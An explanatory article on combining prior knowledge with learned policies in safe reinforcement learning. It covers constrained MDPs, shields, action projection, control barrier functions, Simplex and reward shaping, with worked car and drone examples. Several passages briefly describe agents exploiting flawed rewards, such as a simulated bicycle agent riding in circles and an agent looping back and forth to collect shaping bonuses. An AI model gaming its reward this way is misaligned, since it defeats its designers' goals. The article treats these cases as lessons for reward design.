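# Combining prior knowledge with learned policies in safety-critical reinforcement learning

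## What knowledge-data integration means in safety-critical reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. Much of the field's success has come in games and simulators, where mistakes do no harm, but in a safety-critical setting a mistake can injure people or black out a power grid. Engineers in such settings usually know a good deal before learning starts, such as the laws of motion, the plant's operating rules, and how an experienced operator responds to trouble. Knowledge-data integration means combining this prior knowledge, which does not come from the agent's own training data, with what the agent learns from experience. Researchers disagree about how to combine the two, and above all about which to follow when they conflict.

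### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the agent observes a state (for a car, its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead), chooses an action (brake, hold speed) and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for what just happened. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. This setup is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, such as one trip, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

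Nobody tells the agent which action was right. How it finds out is easiest to see in Q-learning, a widely used method that Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, set out in one line. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and after every step it updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

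Here r is the reward received, s′ the state in which the agent landed, a′ any action available there, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a collision brings a reward of −100 and α is 0.1. The estimate for "hold speed, close to the wall" starts at zero and stays there until the car hits the wall. One crash moves it to −10, and ten crashes move it to about −65. The low value begins to spread back to states further from the wall, where braking would still have helped, only after the car has crashed. Yu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually needs millions of interactions even for relatively simple problems.

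A neural network shortens this process because it applies what the agent learned in one state to similar states. It can also take up far less space than a table. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (Myne, Leahy and Soklaski, 2022) cites the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS-X, whose policy takes up 1.22 gigabytes as a table and 104 kilobytes as a network. However, a network is much harder to verify.

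Nearly everyone uses a simulator so that the agent can make its dangerous mistakes there, but a simulator is itself a model of the world, and policies that work well in one often struggle on the real system. Recorded data do not fill the gap. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that nobody can collect a dataset of cars about to hit someone, so the situations that matter most are the rarest in the data. An agent that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator needs safeguards from its first real action onward. The usual definition of safe reinforcement learning, from García and Fernández (2015) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore covers safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because a method can provide safety in one phase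 but not in the other.

### A budget for unsafe events

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract something from the reward when one occurs. Someone then has to decide how many minutes of travel time a crash is worth, and a bad guess produces either a reckless car or one that never leaves the garage. A constrained Markov decision process avoids the guess by keeping two accounts. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost, a separate number that counts unsafe events. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward per episode under policy π, J_C(π) for the expected total cost, and d for the budget. The problem is then:

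maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace this formulation to work by Eitan Altman in 1999 and treat it as the standard one for the field. Many algorithms solve it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number of at least zero that puts a price on cost. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

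which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r replaced by r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. As training proceeds, the algorithm measures how much cost the current policy incurs and adjusts the price by the rule λ ← λ + η (J_C(π) − d), with η a small step size. Say the budget is 0.01 crashes per trip and the policy currently crashes on 0.03 of its trips. The price rises and the policy grows more careful. Once the crash rate drops below 0.01 the price falls again, and the car speeds up. If the price is still high when training settles, staying within the budget is costing the agent a lot of reward.

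This method finds the optimum for small problems with known probabilities. With neural networks, it is only a way to search for a policy, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026) stress in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that it does not guarantee the final policy will stay within the budget.

A policy that stays within the budget may still be unacceptable to any regulator, because J_C is an average. One crash in 100 trips exactly meets a budget of 0.01 crashes per trip, so a fleet making a million trips could crash 10,000 times without exceeding it. The average also hides how the harm is spread across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well inside a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The multiplier does not correct this, because its update depends only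 on the mean.

Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These figures are weaker evidence against relying on average cost than they appear, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was the algorithm CPO on one task, where the mean cost of 19 was within the budget of 25 but the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 139. CPO also largely failed to do that task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

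The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates limits on expected cost from stricter requirements, which limit the probability of a violation or must hold in every state. For driving, Kushwaha and colleagues write the every-state version as a minimum distance to other vehicles that must hold at each step, including during learning. A cost budget of zero can play the same role, because costs are never negative and so average zero only if violations essentially never happen. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested a zero budget on simulated power grids in *RL2Grid*. In their benchmark, built with grid operators, an agent must run a grid for a month in five-minute steps, and an episode ends if demand goes unmet or part of the network is cut off. With a zero budget, the penalty weight λ can never decrease, because the average cost cannot fall below the budget. The constrained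 agent failed to control even the smallest grid, which had 14 substations, and still broke its limits frequently.

Adding a rule from operators' practice worked far better on that grid. The rule is to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Marchesini and colleagues built it into the training loop, so the learned policy had to act only when a line reached that level. With the algorithm PPO, the share of the month that the grid survived rose from 0.74 to 0.99. With DQN, an older algorithm, it rose from 0.07 to 0.86. Extra training does not explain the gain, since the versions with the rule ran for considerably fewer steps. Similarly, in an earlier grid study, *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021), the agent failed most test scenarios without the operators' knowledge. A cost budget defines what the agent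 must avoid but not how to avoid it, and the operators' rule supplied some of that missing information. It was not enough for larger networks. On grids of 36 and 118 substations, no algorithm scored above 0.29 with either this rule or a second one, which restores the grid's original layout after a disturbance.

### Knowledge as a second source of information

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, gave this kind of learning a definition that Myne and colleagues later largely adopted. Informed machine learning, in their words, learns from "a hybrid information source that consists of data and prior knowledge". The knowledge has to exist before the learning and apart from the data, and it has to enter the process explicitly. That last condition excludes the hunches that any engineer brings to the choice of input variables.

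Their taxonomy sorts methods by the source of the knowledge, how it is represented, and where it enters the learning process. The source may be natural science, social science, expert experience, or everyday facts that nearly everyone knows. They list eight forms of representation, including equations, logic rules, simulation results, knowledge graphs and human feedback, and observe that more formal representations are easier to integrate.

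In a simple example, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. It can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.5 s. At speed v and braking rate b, the stopping distance is v²/2b, here 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. This leaves 10 m to spare, the distance the car covers in 0.5 s at 20 m/s, so it can hold its speed for one decision and still stop just as it reaches the obstacle. If it holds its speed for two decisions, it has only 30 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

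An agent that learns only from experience has to cross the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps to find it. An engineer can write that boundary as an inequality, gap ≥ v²/2b, where v is speed and b is braking deceleration. This knowledge comes from physics and is represented algebraically. Where to integrate it is still an open question, because the same inequality could go into the reward, a simulator, or a device that overrides the driver.

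Much other driving knowledge is harder to write as a formula. Traffic law is prose, and someone has to turn it into a specification, a requirement precise enough for a computer to check. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) describes systems in which a language model translates the rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements using terms such as "always" and "eventually". Language models are also becoming a source of knowledge themselves. In that role they fit the 2019 taxonomy poorly, because von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as validated information, and nobody has validated a language model's answer to a new question before the model gives it.

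Myne and colleagues note that the vocabulary is unsettled, and they add a term of their own. The Lamarr Institute's *Guided Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "guided" but draws on scientific, world and expert knowledge, three of the four sources in the informed-learning taxonomy. Wörmann and colleagues prefer "knowledge augmented". Some engineering papers usually use "knowledge-data-driven", and a variant appears in the title of *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026). "Physics-informed" is narrower because it leaves out law and custom, but the other labels overlap so much that a reader can treat them as names for one idea.

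DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered board games without being given the rules, is a well-known counterexample to this idea. Myne and colleagues object that it used far more computing power than a system that starts with the rules, and call the extra computation arguably wasteful. For safety, the more important difference is that MuZero could lose any number of games without causing harm.

### Where the knowledge enters

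In ordinary machine learning, von Rueden and colleagues identify four places where prior knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of models considered, the learning algorithm, and a final check on the result. Reinforcement learning offers more places because the agent produces its own data by acting, so anything that changes how it acts also changes what it learns from.

The most familiar way to give an agent prior knowledge is through its reward. An engineer can subtract a small amount whenever the car's gap to the vehicle ahead falls below its stopping distance, so that the agent is penalized before a crash as well as after it. Adding such terms is called reward shaping. Manas and Paschke find that many driving systems include traffic rules in their rewards, and they list the difficulty of balancing the terms among the method's main drawbacks.

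Knowledge can also improve the environment model, which predicts the results of an action. If the equations of motion are available, the agent does not have to learn from scratch that a faster car takes longer to stop. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes models built from networks whose structure follows the laws of mechanics, so that only the details have to be learned from experience. Designers can also build such structure into the policy network, or give it a better input. In one adaptive cruise control system in the survey, they gave the agent a "jam-avoiding distance" computed from speed and acceleration limits, and the controller had fewer collisions.

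Prior knowledge can also enter through the training data. Simulated trips and demonstrations by skilled drivers can supplement the agent's own experience. Myne and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose designers first used a simulator to map how well many different gaits worked. When the robot was later damaged, it searched the map for a gait that still worked, and it walked roughly three to five times as fast as it did with uninformed reinforcement learning.

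The harm in trial-and-error learning comes from exploration, in which the agent tries actions whose results it does not yet know. Prior knowledge can restrict or direct exploration. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from an existing policy derived from scarce data or an imperfect simulator. That policy keeps the agent safe while it learns and steers it towards promising regions. The paper proves guarantees for both safety and eventual performance.

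The last entry point for prior knowledge is a check on the policy's actions before the system executes them. The check compares each proposed action with what is known about the system and blocks or replaces it if it is unsafe. Shields and action projection both work this way.

Designers can use several of these at once. Phy-DRL, a system by Cao, Mao and colleagues, adds the learned action to that of a physics-based controller, builds safety into the reward, and edits the links of the neural networks so that they comply with known physics. Lamarr Institute researchers compared more than 100 robotics papers and found that adding knowledge at multiple points can make training more efficient and the resulting policies better. They looked at training time, task performance and transfer to real robots, so their findings provide little evidence about safety.

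### How binding the knowledge is, and when it applies

Two systems can contain the same inequality and behave differently, depending on whether they treat it as a hard limit or as soft guidance. If gap ≥ v²/2b is a hard limit, the system enforces it on every action, whatever the policy has learned. If it is soft guidance, it influences learning, but data can override it. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for breaking the inequality and gains 8 for arriving early. An agent trained on that reward will tailgate, because doing so earns a net 3 points. The budget in a constrained Markov decision process is also soft guidance, despite the name, because it limits an average rather than each individual action.

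A hard limit can fail when the knowledge behind it is wrong. The 40 m in the example holds only if the car brakes at 5 m/s², and on a wet road it may not. This difference between the system the knowledge describes and the real one is called model mismatch. A hard limit repeats the error at every step, while a policy under soft guidance can learn from experience that the number was wrong, though on a road that experience may be a collision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that prior knowledge narrows the search and keeps the agent away from unreasonable actions, but that hand-designed risk measures are usually limited by their designers' assumptions.

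It matters just as much whether the knowledge is used in training, in operation, or in both. A reward exists only in training, so the knowledge it expresses affects operation only as far as the policy has learned it. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, scores pictures of the situations the agent reaches during training. The policy never receives those pictures and acts on numerical measurements alone, so it operates without the model's judgement. A check on actions can run in both phases, but if engineers switch it off after training, the policy may turn out to have relied on it.

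These choices conflict with one another. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, methods with theoretical guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, and methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe while it learns. Researchers take five broad positions on this problem. Advocates of hard limits would compute the 40 m and forbid any action after which the car cannot stop, however well trained the policy is. Others prefer to use knowledge as a guide, so that the car starts with an ordinary braking controller or a shaped reward and learning from data corrects the engineers' mistakes. A more radical group expects a policy to learn when to brake from enough experience, much of it simulated, without being given the formula. Some researchers use language models to supply knowledge that nobody has put into an equation, such as the likelihood that a child is running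 after the ball that just rolled into the road. Others would have a language model draft the rules or actions and use a formal check to decide which reach the car.

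## The case for enforcing knowledge as hard limits

Researchers in control engineering and in formal methods, the study of proving that systems meet their specifications, hold that a machine's safety should not depend on what a neural network learned. Bettina Könighofer and Roderick Bloem helped develop shields. Matthias Althoff's group in Munich works on learning with hard safety guarantees, and Lui Sha designed an earlier scheme, Simplex, in which a simple verified controller backs up a complex one. All of them would put a separate component around the policy to compute the safe action set, the actions after which the system can still stay safe at every later step, and block or replace any other action.

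Advocates of hard limits begin with the ways soft guidance can fail. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a designer may leave something out of the reward, and the agent may find an unsafe way to score well. Even a correct reward does not protect the system in situations that training never covered. Testing the finished network more thoroughly reduces these worries but does not remove them, since nobody can test every state.

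The safety argument for a hard limit does not depend on the learned policy, so it still holds if engineers retrain or replace that policy. Engineers also have much less to analyse. For the delivery drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the destination and air temperature may affect performance but not collisions, so the model used to compute the shield can omit them. Exact methods can then compute a shield for a problem that is too large for them to find the best policy. According to the article, these methods can currently handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

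### Building a shield

Building a shield starts with a model of how the system responds to each action. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. It can head north, east, south or west, but a south-west wind may push it off course. To get an absolute guarantee of safety, engineers ignore how likely each outcome is and treat the model as a two-player game, in which the drone picks a direction and the wind then picks any cell where the drone could end up.

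The specification comes next. For the drone, it is never to enter a cell with a building. Temporal logic can express richer requirements, such as reaching the target within 30 minutes. Software converts the temporal logic formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress towards meeting the requirement, and combines it with the model so that every violation leads to a state marked unsafe. Requirements that something should happen "eventually", with no deadline, are harder to enforce because no finite stretch of behaviour violates them. A shield can at least keep the drone's target within reach by preventing flights that would drain the battery too early.

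The safe action set comes from working backwards. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. The algorithm repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the system into trouble:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, some response of the environment leads from s into Dₖ}

The computation stops when a pass adds nothing new to the set, now called D, after a time proportional to the size of the model. In the drone example, one empty cell lies next to buildings, and whichever way the drone heads, the wind can carry it into one. That cell joins D on the first pass. Cells from which the wind can force the drone into that cell join on the second. The states outside D form the winning region, where the drone can always avoid a crash whatever the wind does. In each of those states, the safe action set contains every action that cannot lead into D.

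For the car in the earlier example, the unsafe states are those in which it touches the obstacle while moving. Working backwards from them identifies every combination of speed and gap at which even full braking comes too late, which is where the gap is less than v²/2b. The engineer's inequality therefore gives the edge of the winning region by algebra instead of search. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the car can hold its speed for one 0.5 s step and still just stop in time. Accelerating at 1 m/s² would leave it doing 20.5 m/s with 39.9 m to go, and it would need 42 m to stop. The safe action set is every acceleration from −5 m/s² (full braking) to 0.

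Few systems with continuous states have such a simple formula. Reachability analysis, the main alternative, computes an enclosure around all the states the system could reach under any disturbance within stated bounds, and accepts an action only if the whole enclosure is safe. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one precise form of it becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. Another form uses simpler geometric shapes, and its computing time grows much more slowly. Because its enclosures must overestimate the set of reachable states, it rejects some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the model is right.

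### Enforcing the safe action set

Suppose the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the policy outputs 1 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep that action from reaching the engine.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a short list of possible actions, it sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescales the rest:

π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of the safe actions), for each safe action a

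When acceleration is ruled out, a policy that would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold speed with 0.3 and brake with 0.2 instead holds speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4. The method needs the whole safe action set at every step, which is easy to find for three actions but hard for a continuous range. The continuous version that Krasowski and colleagues proposed works only if the full range and the safe set are both boxes with the same centre.

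Replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The safe action may be chosen at random from the safe set or come from a failsafe controller. For example, a car might brake fully. Because replacement needs only one verified action, it can require the least computation of the methods.

Action projection looks for the safe action closest to the original:

minimise ‖ã − a‖² subject to ã being in the safe action set

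Here ã = 0, so the car holds its speed. Projection changes each action as little as possible and is especially common in continuous control.

Control barrier functions supply the constraint for many such projections. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. They then limit how fast it may fall, with a positive constant κ:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

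For the car, h can be the spare distance, gap − v²/2b. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes a ≤ b(κh/v − 1). At 20 m/s with a 50 m gap, h is 10 m. With κ = 2 per second, the limit is a ≤ 0, the same as before. With κ = 1, it is a ≤ −2.5, so the car must already be braking. Once the spare distance is gone, the car must brake at the full 5 m/s² with either value of κ. κ therefore determines how abruptly the car may brake at the end. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, the projection is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The hard part is finding h, especially when the obstacles move.

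Other designers use a predictive filter, which searches for a plan that ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the policy's action. If the filter finds no plan at the next step, the system carries out the rest of the previous one.

Sha's Simplex design switches between controllers instead of changing individual actions. The complex controller, here the learned policy, runs the system while the state is well inside a region from which a simple, verified controller can recover. Near the edge of that region, a switch gives control to the simple controller, which for the car could be an ordinary emergency brake. Engineers have to verify only the brake and the switch. Only one controller controls the system at a time, unlike in designs that blend a learned action with that of a prior controller.

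The SeC-Learning Machine (2024), by Cao, Mao, Sha and colleagues, applies Simplex to a policy that keeps learning on the real machine. The student is the learned policy, a version of their Phy-DRL, and the teacher is a verified controller based on a physical model. The teacher only has to keep the system safe, but when it takes over, its actions are also used to correct what the student has learned. The safety argument does not depend on the student's success. The group tested the system on a pole balanced on a cart and on a real four-legged robot.

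### What the guarantee assumes

The central proposition in Krasowski and colleagues is that if the system starts in a provably safe state, a safe action is always available until the episode ends. This follows by induction, because an action counts as safe only if every state it might lead to is safe and also offers a safe action.

The guarantee depends on its premises, above all on the model. The model can be crude, because engineers may replace details with a disturbance of limited size, but the actual disturbance must stay within those limits. If a gust is stronger than the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer holds. The sensors must also report the state to within known errors. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Some collisions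 also cannot be prevented, such as when another driver rams a car from behind. Engineers therefore often prove a weaker property, known in driving as legal safety, which does not count collisions that other road users make inevitable as violations.

Krasowski and colleagues accept that these methods do not apply without a suitable model. Even with one, rounding errors in their experiments sometimes left the projection with no solution, and they had to reuse an earlier result or fall back on a failsafe controller.

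### What safeguards do to learning

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on methods that give hard guarantees in both training and operation, and ran the first benchmark to compare masking, replacement and projection. The agents had to balance a pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. The team trained five versions of standard algorithms, each with ten random seeds.

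On the quadrotor, three of the algorithms without safeguards (TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions) produced policies with safety-violation scores of 0.94 to 0.96 in 30 test episodes. Every safeguarded policy scored 0.00. This shows that the software worked as the theory predicted, but the test could not have exposed a faulty model, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the safeguard assumed. PPO with a short list of discrete actions and no safeguard also had no violations in testing, and only one of its safeguarded variants equalled its reward of −0.11. However, nothing assured its safety during training.

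The safeguards improved performance where the unprotected agents had failed. With TD3, the mean reward rose from −0.90 to −0.25 with projection, −0.19 with replacement and −0.16 with masking. Replacement performed best on average over all five algorithms, although it is the crudest method. With SAC, the safeguard altered 52% of the actions under projection and only 5% under replacement with a random safe action. One likely reason is that projection leaves the system at the edge of the safe region. In the car example, projecting to 0 uses up all 10 m of spare distance, and half a second later full braking is the only safe action left.

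A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of states where it would learn nothing useful. In one demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone, which the shield's model treated as trying to hit it. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions.

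Yet correcting an action also confuses learning, because the agent chose one action and the system carried out another. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield chose. The quadrotor results suggest this is bad advice for some algorithms. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, and replacement actions don't come from that policy. When Krasowski and colleagues trained continuous PPO on the replacement actions, the safeguard still corrected 86% of the final policy's actions, and the mean reward was −0.43. Training on the original actions, with a penalty for each correction, reduced the share to 10% and raised the reward to −0.28. They recommend training on replacement actions only if the algorithm can learn from another policy's actions.

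Projection has a deeper problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Accelerations of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² are all unsafe for the car and all project to 0, so the car moves the same way and receives the same reward in each case. The agent's data therefore don't distinguish an output of 2 from one of 0.5, or show in which direction to improve the policy. With several action variables, only some of this information is lost. If the car also steers, the data still show which steering angle is better, but they contain no information about changes to the action perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

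How much harm this does depends on where engineers put the projection. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic sees the original actions, and its estimate should be flat beyond the boundary:

Q(s, 0.5) = Q(s, 1) = Q(s, 2) = Q(s, 0)

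A flat estimate can't guide the policy's training because its slope is zero. If the projection is instead the last layer of the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, but the policy's gradient can still be zero. The algorithm computes that gradient by multiplying the critic's slope by the rate at which the projected action changes with the original one. For the car, that rate is zero whenever the original action is above 0.

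Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value, so neither rules out the best safe behaviour. For a class of algorithms with random policies, including A2C, they also prove that every training update is identical. The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which output a single action for each state. In the environment version, the critic is never perfectly flat in practice, and its errors may leave enough slope to learn from, whereas in the policy version the slope is exactly zero.

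Their experiments with TD3, which trains deterministic policies, support this on three of four tasks. In the navigation task, a robot finds its way around obstacles, and in the energy task, an agent runs a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns, where closer to zero is better. Each remedy appears with the best of the four weights they tried, which somewhat overstates how well the remedies perform.

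| Task | Projection in environment | Projection in policy | Environment, with reward penalty | Policy, with distance loss | Policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

All three remedies penalise the agent for the distance between its own action and the projected one. With a weight of 1 and squared distances, the three accelerations now receive penalties of 0.25, 1 and 4, so the policy again has a signal for which way to move. Engineers subtract this penalty from the reward in the environment version, and can add it directly to the training loss in the policy version. The penalty depends only on the present step, so it pulls the policy only as far as the boundary, and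 the car learns to hold its speed. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that also predicts all future penalties. With this critic, the car can learn to brake gently now, because holding speed tends to lead to a large correction later.

The penalty critic did better than the simpler distance loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The distance loss did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. Both policy versions take 3 to 12 times as long to train as the environment version, because training them requires differentiating through the projection.

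The penalty also needs careful tuning. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 in the environment version lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation with A2C, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and also raised the average number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100, even though the penalty was meant to make the policy rely less on the safeguard.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a different mapping, the ray mask, which avoids aliasing by pulling every action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance from that centre. The car's safe set runs from −5 to 0, centred at −2.5. The mask maps 2 to 0, 1 to −0.56 and 0.5 to −0.83, so the three actions stay distinct. But it also changes safe actions. Holding speed, for example, becomes braking at 1.1 m/s². A curved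 version they propose reduces this braking to about 0.5 m/s².

Walter and colleagues trained policies through differentiable simulators, which directly calculate how a change in the action would change the reward. They report that training with safeguards matched or exceeded training without them on three control tasks. They also recommend keeping safeguards on in simulation, even though accidents there are harmless, because a policy trained without them may learn to depend on unsafe actions and then perform badly or fail when the safeguard blocks those actions on the real system.

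### When the knowledge is wrong

The most serious objection is that the shield's model may be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Full braking from 50 m would stop the car just in time, but the shield still assumes 5 m/s² and approves holding speed. Half a second later, the car has 40 m left and needs 50 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). The shield's safety proof is still valid, but it assumes the braking available on a dry road.

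Errors that make the shield too cautious are less dramatic but can last longer. If the car could brake at 6 m/s² but the shield assumed less, it would forbid some safe actions and prevent the agent from gathering the experience that might show they are safe.

The usual reply is to build the uncertainty into the model. If braking may be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the shield should assume 4, and the guarantee then covers both roads. But on a dry road, the car then has to start braking 10 m earlier than necessary at 20 m/s, and 22.5 m earlier at 30 m/s. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the shield permits only full braking, although anything from full braking to holding speed would be safe. Covering ice as well, at perhaps 2 m/s², would require a gap of 100 m at 20 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent with only one or a few permitted actions cannot learn properly, and that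 a shield that is too conservative would leave an automated vehicle standing at the side of the road forever.

A probabilistic shield permits an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε. If a car's speed is unsafe only on a wet road, and there is a 2% chance that the road is wet, a shield with ε = 0.05 lets the car hold its speed and one with ε = 0.01 does not. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested probabilistic shields on a drone with a 5% chance in each cell of being blown off course. With ε = 0, the drone flew around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone, and learned faster than with no shield or with ε = 0.

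But ε does not limit the total risk. In the article's example, the chance of failure over four steps must stay below 10%, so the agent can take the risky action at most once. The shield permits that action at every step, because each time the agent could still behave safely from then on. Similarly, a car that took the 2% risk on 50 days with independent weather would have a 64% chance of at least one crash. A shield that tracked earlier risks could limit the total risk, but it is hard to compute and tends to be overcautious, because it restricts the agent even after risks that turned out well. The probabilities are also prior knowledge and may be wrong.

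Adaptive shields try to correct the knowledge during operation. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that pairs the check on actions with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what the system actually did. A later version starts with several candidate models and guarantees safety as long as at least one of them remains correct. A car with a dry-road model and a wet-road model would drive as if the road were wet, permitting only actions that are safe under both models, until braking ruled one out. If the road were icy and neither model covered ice, the guarantee would not hold. Other methods learn the size of the disturbances from data, which makes the shield less cautious but makes the guarantee only as good as the data. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the proof that learning algorithms still converge with a shield holds only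 if the shield's corrections stay the same over time, so it does not cover a shield whose corrections change during learning.

Switching to a verified controller, as in Simplex, reduces the amount of knowledge that has to be right. An emergency brake depends on far fewer assumptions than a policy for overtaking, and engineers can test it separately in the rain. But the rule for when to switch still contains a braking figure. If that figure is 5 m/s² and the switch happens at a gap of 40 m, the brake takes over 10 m too late on the wet road. To be safe in both wet and dry conditions, the system has to switch at 50 m, so the car brakes as early as it would with a robust margin.

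## The case for letting knowledge guide learning and data correct it

Because the engineers' braking figure may be wrong on a wet road, many researchers in machine learning and robotics would instead give it to the agent as a starting point and let experience revise it. They think knowledge should make learning faster and its early stages less dangerous, without limiting how good the final policy can become.

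*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that chooses drug doses for a new patient. Engineers can use earlier patients' records to model how a body responds, and a controller based on that model can aim to keep the new patient within safe bounds. But this patient will respond somewhat differently, and if the model is fixed, the doses never adapt to that difference. Without a model, the agent can discover that a dose is harmful only by giving it. Tian and colleagues therefore want the controller to rely mostly on the model at first, and less as data about this patient accumulate. A shield alone does not achieve this, because it rules out some doses but does not determine which of the others is best.

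### Rewards that speed learning without changing its goal

Reward shaping is a simple way to provide guidance, but it can teach the wrong behaviour even when the knowledge behind it is correct. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

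*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which bonuses avoid this problem. Klassen's (2016) course slides on the paper, which have the same title, illustrate the problem with a small example. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A designer then adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

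The solution is to choose a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. For a step from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and then back therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

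The general argument comes from adding up the shaping terms over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

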